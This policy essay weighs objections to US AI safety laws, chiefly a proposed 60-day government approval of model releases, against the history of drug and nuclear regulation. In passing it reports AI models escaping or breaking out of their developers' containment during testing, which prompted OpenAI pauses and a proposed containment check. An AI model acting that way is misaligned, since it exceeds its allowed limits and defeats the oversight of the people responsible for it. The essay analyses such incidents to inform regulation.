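Until the 1970s, electric utilities, a federal agency and a congressional committee controlled American nuclear policy. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes how citizens' groups and ambitious politicians broke up this arrangement and brought in stricter regulation. Reactors became far more expensive to build, and scholars have argued ever since about how much of the increase regulation caused.

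MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.* summarizes an analysis of 50 years of construction data, which found that changes in safety regulation could account for some of the excess cost of nuclear plants. The cost of containment buildings, which keep radioactive material inside after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but only partly because of safety rules. The researchers also found that workers at recent sites were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected, and that later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first one. These causes are hard to separate completely, because safety rules can themselves lower productivity, for example when workers have to wait for an inspector or redo a weld.

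In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke notes that reactor costs rose in the United States but not in several other countries, and attributes the American increase to policy choices. Those countries also regulate reactor safety, so safe reactors don't have to keep getting more expensive. But the comparison doesn't show which American policies raised costs.

Germany went much further than regulating its reactors. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, it immediately shut down almost half of them and decided to close the rest by 2022. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, found that electricity from coal and imports mostly replaced the lost nuclear power. They estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year, more than 70 percent of it from deaths due to air pollution. An early version of the abstract, quoted in Marginal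 Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), gives a figure of 1,100 additional deaths a year.

The published version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), lowered the estimated cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. The figure of 1,100 deaths comes from the earlier estimate and shouldn't be paired with the later one. Both versions concluded that policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

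A rough calculation supports this. By 2011 the world's nuclear plants had operated for about 14,500 reactor-years and had two disasters on the scale of Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, Germany's 17 reactors would have had a 0.23 percent chance of a disaster each year. If one cost €500 billion, more than twice the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima, closing all 17 would avoid expected harm of about €1.2 billion a year. That is less than half the lowest estimate of the phase-out's cost. German reactors also had a safer design than Chernobyl's. If the purpose was to protect Germans' lives, the phase-out was probably perverse, although it would have done much less damage if Germany had closed its coal plants first.

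### What an accident costs the rest of an industry

Safety rules can also preserve benefits, because a serious accident may end an industry. The German government had extended the lives of its reactors only months before the Fukushima accident in Japan, which then led Germany to abandon nuclear power. Stricter Japanese safety rules might therefore have kept German reactors running.

The American nuclear industry was already declining when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, though people often blame the accident for starting the decline. Utilities had ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and borrowing had become expensive. They had also canceled dozens of earlier orders before the accident. Afterward, regulators stopped licensing new plants for months and imposed many new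 requirements, and utilities canceled dozens more reactors. The accident may well have deepened the decline, but it's hard to say by how much, because the economic problems continued.

Suppose the $100 billion accident in the earlier example would also lead governments to suspend similar AI models for two years, at a cost of $200 billion a year. The total harm would be $500 billion, and the three-month delay would be worthwhile if the probability of an accident exceeded 0.8 percent, down from 4 percent.

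This has already happened in AI, in a mild form. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 both followed failures to contain its own models, and there is no sign that SB 53 has delayed any model for as long. So far, safety failures seem to have delayed OpenAI's work more than the safety law has.

### Disclosure rules and rules that can stop a release

The losses in medicine and nuclear power came mainly from rules that kept products off the market. The FDA could hold up a drug for years, and the German government closed working reactors. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require disclosure, and neither requires developers to get government approval before releasing a model.

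A disclosure rule that costs a developer $2 million and delays nothing would pay for itself if it reduced the probability of a $100 billion accident from 0.1 percent to 0.098 percent. Such a rule can therefore be worthwhile even if it does very little, but not if it does nothing at all. This is why the futility claim is a more serious objection to SB 53 than the claim that benefits will be lost or delayed.

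Herbosch similarly argues in *Beyond the False Dichotomy* that documentation and clear lines of accountability can make AI safer with very little harm to innovation. He relies on legal analysis rather than measurements of that harm, but his conclusion fits the history of drugs and reactors.

A disclosure rule can still delay a release if it holds a developer to a promise in its safety framework, but the developer chose that promise and can change it. The MONITOR Act would leave the decision to the government.

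### Open research and open-weight models

The AI Alliance's warning about open research depended on SB 1047's liability for modified copies of a model, which SB 53 doesn't impose. SB 53 also doesn't cover a university laboratory that studies a published model, because the laboratory uses far too little computing power. The law could therefore discourage open research only through its effect on the few companies that train the largest models.

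Evidence on related questions doesn't settle whether SB 53 has such an effect. The best American open-weight models trail the best Chinese ones, but American companies were already keeping their most capable models private before the law, partly for commercial reasons. Meta withheld some open-weight models from the European Union, which shows that legal risk can affect such releases, but the law at issue was about data protection. American stem cell research suffered for a few years after the 2001 restriction took away federal funding, but SB 53 doesn't do that.

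The claim that SB 53 itself chills open research is still a prediction. Researchers could test it by comparing developers the law covers with those just below its thresholds, before and after January 2026. They could count the models each group publishes openly and the safety papers its employees write, and measure how soon after training the models come out. The result would be uncertain because there are few developers, and some may publish less regardless of the law because they fear hackers will use their models.

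Even a clear fall in open releases would not be enough to support the jeopardy claim. If a developer kept a model private because tests showed that it could help someone make a weapon, the public would lose the model's benefits, but the rule would have worked as intended. Supporting the claim requires evidence about models that people could have used safely.

### Differing state laws

In August 2025 OpenAI warned that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety". It mentioned 1,000 bills then before state legislatures, and asked readers to imagine the Space Race if state regulations had held back the development of transistors. OpenAI offered only an assertion and an analogy, and did not estimate how much the rules would slow innovation. Most bills never become law, and OpenAI said that only a subset of the 1,000 would make up the patchwork. A year later it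 asked California to make SB 53 stronger.

The argument has had mixed success in Washington. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Herbosch notes that a presidential order in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that obstruct innovation. He argues that suspending state laws would not give companies the certainty they want, because it would still be unclear how existing law applies to AI.

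Will Rinehart's rough upper estimate of the first-year cost of an early version of the RAISE Act was about $560,000. The table shows what would happen if every state's law cost that much and no work for one state could be reused for another.

| Number of different state laws | Total cost | Share of revenue for a $500 million developer | Share for a $50 billion developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $560,000 | 0.11% | 0.001% |
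| 3 | $1.7 million | 0.34% | 0.003% |
| 50 | $28 million | 5.6% | 0.06% |

On these assumptions, three laws are a nuisance, while 50 could seriously burden a developer just above the revenue threshold. The real cost of three should be lower, because the laws overlap. A developer that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours has also met California's usual 15-day deadline, and a safety framework written for one state will need only modest changes for another. Illinois's audits could cost more than all of this paperwork, but that cost doesn't come from having different laws, since a national law that required audits would cost developers just as much.

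Some provisions also add more protection than others. The Illinois audits add protection that California's law lacks, whereas a fourth state that defined "incident" slightly differently would add legal work and hardly any protection. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to ask developers how many hours they spend on each state's requirements, subtract the hours that a single national law would need, and compare the remainder with what the extra provisions achieve. A national law that made the rules uniform by dropping the audits would save money but lose the protection that the audits provide.

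### Medical and scientific gains

Opponents of SB 1047 also warned that slower AI research would mean slower progress in medicine. The drug case shows that regulation can delay treatments by years, but those delays came from regulating the drugs themselves. To extend the argument to AI, critics have to show that a rule delays a model, that the model would have helped scientists more than existing ones, and that patients would have received treatments sooner as a result.

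Suppose a new model would help researchers find treatments that save 12,000 more lives a year than those they could find with existing models. If the model were delayed by a month, about 1,000 fewer lives would be saved. This is true even if clinical trials take years, because the trials would start and finish a month later. Supporters of AI rules therefore shouldn't dismiss a short delay just because drug development is slow.

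The claim is weaker when something other than AI limits progress. If researchers already have more promising drugs than they have the money or patients to test, a better model may add candidates without making any treatment available sooner. It could still help if it helped them choose better candidates or design faster trials. Many specialized scientific systems also use far less computing power than the threshold in SB 53, so the law doesn't apply to them. Researchers could look for real losses by tracking projects that depend on a particular model and recording when it became available, when trials began, and what else delayed the work.

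SB 53 is unlikely to cause such a loss unless it starts to delay models. If a law made developers wait for approval, the number of lives lost in the example would depend directly on how long the government took to decide.

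## A worked test: government approval before a model is released

Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced a bill of this kind, the MONITOR Act, on December 3, 2026. Hashim and colleagues describe it as "a full-on licensing regime for advanced AI models". A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the regime and rely on independent verification organizations to examine the models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to make developers submit their most powerful models for government testing before selling them.

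In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, Schiff promises "commonsense regulations" for the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had already praised the idea of "truly independent monitors within the AI companies". That essay mostly argues that doing nothing is dangerous, which supports acting but doesn't show why approval would be better than, say, audits. Hashim and colleagues call the bill and the SAFE AI Act "the strongest and most comprehensive pieces of legislation to date", though they concede that none of the new bills is perfect.

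Opponents have had only days to respond, but their general objections to approval are familiar. The American Enterprise Institute prefers transparency rules, and Marc Andreessen wants American companies to build AI as fast as they can. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, which set up voluntary reviews of new models, disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

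### What would happen without the bill

Ten days after that order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, the controls forced Anthropic to withdraw both models from public access, though the company has since released newer Fable models. The think tank calls the result "de facto licensing". Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

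So a critic can't assume that developers would otherwise release models without government review. If the government's informal reviews already take 40 days, a compulsory 60-day review adds only 20. The bill might save time by making the process more predictable. Within a week of the June controls, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked the department to explain its legal authority, review process and criteria (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). In August, Schiff and four other Democratic senators argued in a letter published by Sen. Gillibrand's office (2026) that predictable reviews need a statute, and that "clear standards will strengthen, not weaken, national security". But a later president could abandon the informal reviews, and the bill would then add the full 60 days.

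Congress may change many details before any vote, so this section tests one plausible version of the law and then varies it. The test assumes that each review takes 60 days and that developers can keep training their models and using them in-house while they wait. It also assumes that the law covers every developer, wherever it is based, that has more than $500 million in annual revenue and releases an advanced model in the United States. These assumptions are not taken from the bill.

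### What a 60-day review would cost

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it found that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. A review that stopped development for 60 days would therefore set progress back by 60/110, or about 0.55, of a doubling. Since 2^0.55 is about 1.5, a developer that would have reached a time horizon of 40 hours by a given date would reach only about 27 hours.

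A review that delays only the release sets the developer back far less. The developer can work on its next model during the review, though it loses some income and feedback from customers. The public would get each model about 60 days later, but this delay would stay the same after every review. If each review stopped development, the delay would grow, as the table shows. Its last two columns use the two estimates of the American lead over China discussed earlier, 93 days and about eight months, and assume that Chinese developers keep their pace.

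| Reviews that stop development | Days lost | Time horizon shorter by a factor of | If the lead is 93 days | If the lead is 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1.5 | US still leads by 33 days | US still leads by 6 months |
| 2 | 120 | 2.1 | China leads by 27 days | US still leads by 4 months |
| 4 | 240 | 4.6 | China leads by 147 days | The lead is almost gone |

### The six objections

The perversity claim could be that, within two years of the law taking effect, the developers it covers will have at least 10 percent more serious incidents than they would have had without it. One possible cause is that models would spend longer inside the companies, perhaps another 60 days, which gives accidents there more time to happen. The attack on Hugging Face and the Claude break-ins both happened during testing, so an approval requirement for releases would have prevented neither. Developers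 might also avoid looking for dangers that could block a release, much as some landowners in North Carolina cut their trees early to keep woodpeckers away. Independent verifiers reduce this temptation because they can look for the dangers themselves, provided that developers can't choose the most lenient verifier. The law would be perverse only if the extra accidents in-house outnumbered the accidents after release that reviews prevent. That seems unlikely, but nobody has good figures for either.

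Relocation is easier to judge. The assumed law is a market-access rule, so a developer that moved to London would still need approval to release its model to Americans. Even when strict export rules favored foreign satellite makers, only 1.9 percent of the companies surveyed said they had moved production or research abroad because of the rules. Both points count against a critic who predicts that the law will cause at least a fifth of the covered developers to move their headquarters or main research staff abroad within three years. Developers are more likely to launch some models abroad first, as companies have launched many products late in the European Union. Americans would then get some American models later than people in other countries.

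The futility claim might be that at least a quarter of the covered models will reach Americans without a serious review. Unreviewed releases would be easy to detect because releases are public and there are only about five frontier developers. The quality of the reviews is a bigger worry. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a different proposal, warns that an approval requirement "binds in proportion to" the capacity of the agency behind it. The regulator will have about three reviews under way at any time if five developers each release four models a year, but about 21 if every fortnightly update counts as a new model. The definition of a new model could therefore determine whether reviews are thorough or a formality.

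Compliance also depends on the penalties. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaches of its disclosure rules (Rep. Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). If a new model added 5 percent to the revenue of a developer that takes in $50 billion a year, releasing it without approval would bring in almost $7 million a day. An approval law with the same maximum fine would therefore need stronger enforcement, such as a court order to withdraw the model. Even a court order would do little about a Chinese developer that publishes an open-weight model and has no business in the United States. Americans could still download the model, just as people turned to pornographic websites that ignored age-verification laws.

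The objection about foreign rivals depends mainly on whether development continues during the review. One testable version is that, within two years, a Chinese model will lead the main public rankings for three consecutive months in which an American model would have led without the law. American stem cell research slumped for a few years after the 2001 funding restriction, but that policy held back the research itself, which a release review doesn't do. A review also makes Chinese developers wait longer to distill new American models. American companies could still lose customers. The best Chinese open-weight model was only 64 days behind the frontier when its weights were released, so with a 60-day wait, the American model it matched would have been on the market for just four days before it arrived.

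Critics who expect large companies to gain could predict that, within five years, at least a fifth fewer new companies will release advanced models than would have without the law. After the 1962 drug amendments, research productivity suffered much more at small companies than at the largest ones. Waiting is also harder for a small company. A startup that spends $10 million a month and has nothing else to sell would use up about $20 million during a 60-day review, whereas OpenAI could keep selling its previous model. The assumed revenue threshold would exempt that startup, but not a developer that has just passed $500 million in revenue and depends on one new model.

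The claim that benefits will come late is almost certainly true. Shortening the three-month delay in the earlier example to 60 days would lower its cost from $2 billion to about $1.3 billion. The review would then be worthwhile if the chance of an accident without it exceeded 2.6 percent, down from 4 percent. If the government already reviews models informally, the bill adds less delay but also less safety. The history of drug approval gives some reason to expect reviews to run long if the regulator has too few staff and no deadlines.

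| Objection | Deciding feature | Verdict on a 60-day review of releases | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will become less safe | Who chooses the tests, and how risky models are in-house | Probably wrong | Low |
| Developers will leave | Whether the law applies to foreign companies' releases | Wrong about companies, but some launches may happen abroad first | High |
| Nobody can enforce it | The regulator's staff, the penalties and the definition of a new model | Mostly wrong for American models, mostly right for foreign open-weight ones | Moderate |
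| Foreign rivals will pull ahead | Whether development continues during the review | Probably wrong | Moderate |
| Large companies will gain | The revenue threshold | Wrong for most startups, partly right for developers just above the threshold | Moderate |
| Benefits will be lost or delayed | The length of the review and the chance of an accident | Right about the delay, uncertain about whether it outweighs the safety gained | High for the delay, low for the balance |

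### How the verdicts change with the design

If the law made developers stop training during a review, the objection about foreign rivals would become the strongest of the six. With an American lead of three months, two reviews would put China ahead. Developers would also be more likely to relocate if the rule covered only training inside the United States. Such a rule would apply by location, like the Chinese ban that drove out perhaps half of the country's bitcoin miners. Lawmakers could avoid this by covering any model sold to Americans, wherever it was trained, but that would not protect the American lead.

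A deadline for the regulator's decision limits the benefits lost to delay only if missing it has a consequence. If the developer must keep waiting, the deadline may do little to reduce delay. But if the law allows release once the deadline passes, an overworked regulator may approve dangerous models by default. Lawmakers could allow one extension if the regulator gives written reasons. They should also fund enough reviewers to meet deadlines without rushing, because some disputed evidence suggests that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines were more likely to prove unsafe.

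The delay before the law takes effect also matters. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months. At METR's rate, that is five doublings, so models would by then handle tasks 32 times as long, and a coverage threshold based on today's models might be badly out of date. Writing rules in a hurry also causes problems. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists many duties that the July version of that bill would have given its regulator, and that version set a 180-day deadline for all the rules it required.

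A revenue threshold protects small companies, but under the assumed law it would also let a well-funded startup with hardly any revenue release a dangerous model without a review. Dropping the threshold would close this gap but make the objection about large companies much stronger. One compromise is to review any model above a very high level of computing power or dangerous ability, and have the government pay for the review when the developer is small.

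Requiring approval for internal use as well would do the most to answer the safety objection, because the worst known incidents happened before release. In September, ARI and its allies asked the Senate for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally", and the SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators do this. But developers use their newest models to help build the next ones, so making them wait 60 days to use a model themselves would bring back much of the disadvantage of stopping development. A quick check of the developer's containment before the model starts work would address escapes like last summer's with a fraction of the delay.

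### The Senate proposal to block unsafe models

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a different approach. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill within days. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) then described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The draft was not among the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared in December.

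The main difference is that if the government does nothing, an approval law keeps the model off the market, while a blocking law lets the developer release it. Suppose companies want to release 20 advanced models in a year. If each one waits 60 days for approval, the total delay is 1,200 days. If the government instead blocks two of them for 120 days each, the total is 240 days. Blocking therefore weakens the objections about lost benefits and small companies, but it strengthens the futility claim, because the government has to notice the danger in time, and acting a week after a developer has published an open-weight model is too late.

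American drug law before 1962 combined the two, since companies could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected within 60 days. A similar AI law would require developers to submit every advanced model for testing but would hold back only those the regulator objected to. How well this worked would depend on how easily the regulator could object. Under the draft bill Anthropic circulated, the government would have to persuade a court. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this might make blocking a dangerous model harder than it is today.

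Overriding state laws adds a risk that the MONITOR Act avoids. If the federal government rarely used its blocking power, Americans could lose Illinois's audits and get little in return. ARI and its allies urged Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". A draft that overrode only state laws on approving and blocking models would largely avoid this problem.

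### What to measure from the first day

Researchers will need figures from before the law takes effect as well as after, so the government should start collecting them while Congress is still debating. It should also count fairly small incidents. *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, and events that severe are too rare to show whether a law is working. The following measurements would be the most useful.

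- For every advanced model, the dates when training ended, when the developer first used it in-house, when it applied for approval, when the regulator decided, and when the model came out in the United States and abroad. The same dates for models that go through today's informal reviews would show how much delay the law adds.
- Serious flaws that reviewers find and developers fix before release, and flaws that come to light only afterward.
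- Incidents in-house and after release, along with how long each model had been in use. If incidents per day in-house stay the same but the number of days rises, the law is probably adding to that risk.
- The hours that developers spend on safety tests of their own, apart from those they spend preparing applications. A fall would support the claim that companies leave the work to the verifiers.
- Where developers keep their headquarters, research staff and largest training runs, and where founders of new AI companies choose to start them.
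- The number of days by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, counting both from the end of training and from release. If only the gap in release dates shrinks, the law is delaying products but not development.
- The cost of each review to the developer, by annual revenue, and the number of companies that release their first advanced model each year.
- Models released without approval, reviews that end only because time has run out, and the number of qualified reviewers for each application.
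- How many people use each new model in its first 60 days, and what they use it for that older models couldn't do. This would give a rough value for the benefits that people miss while they wait.

Developers will want to keep some of these dates secret because they reveal how far ahead a company is. The regulator could publish them after a year's delay. At METR's rate, the models involved would by then be more than three doublings behind the frontier.
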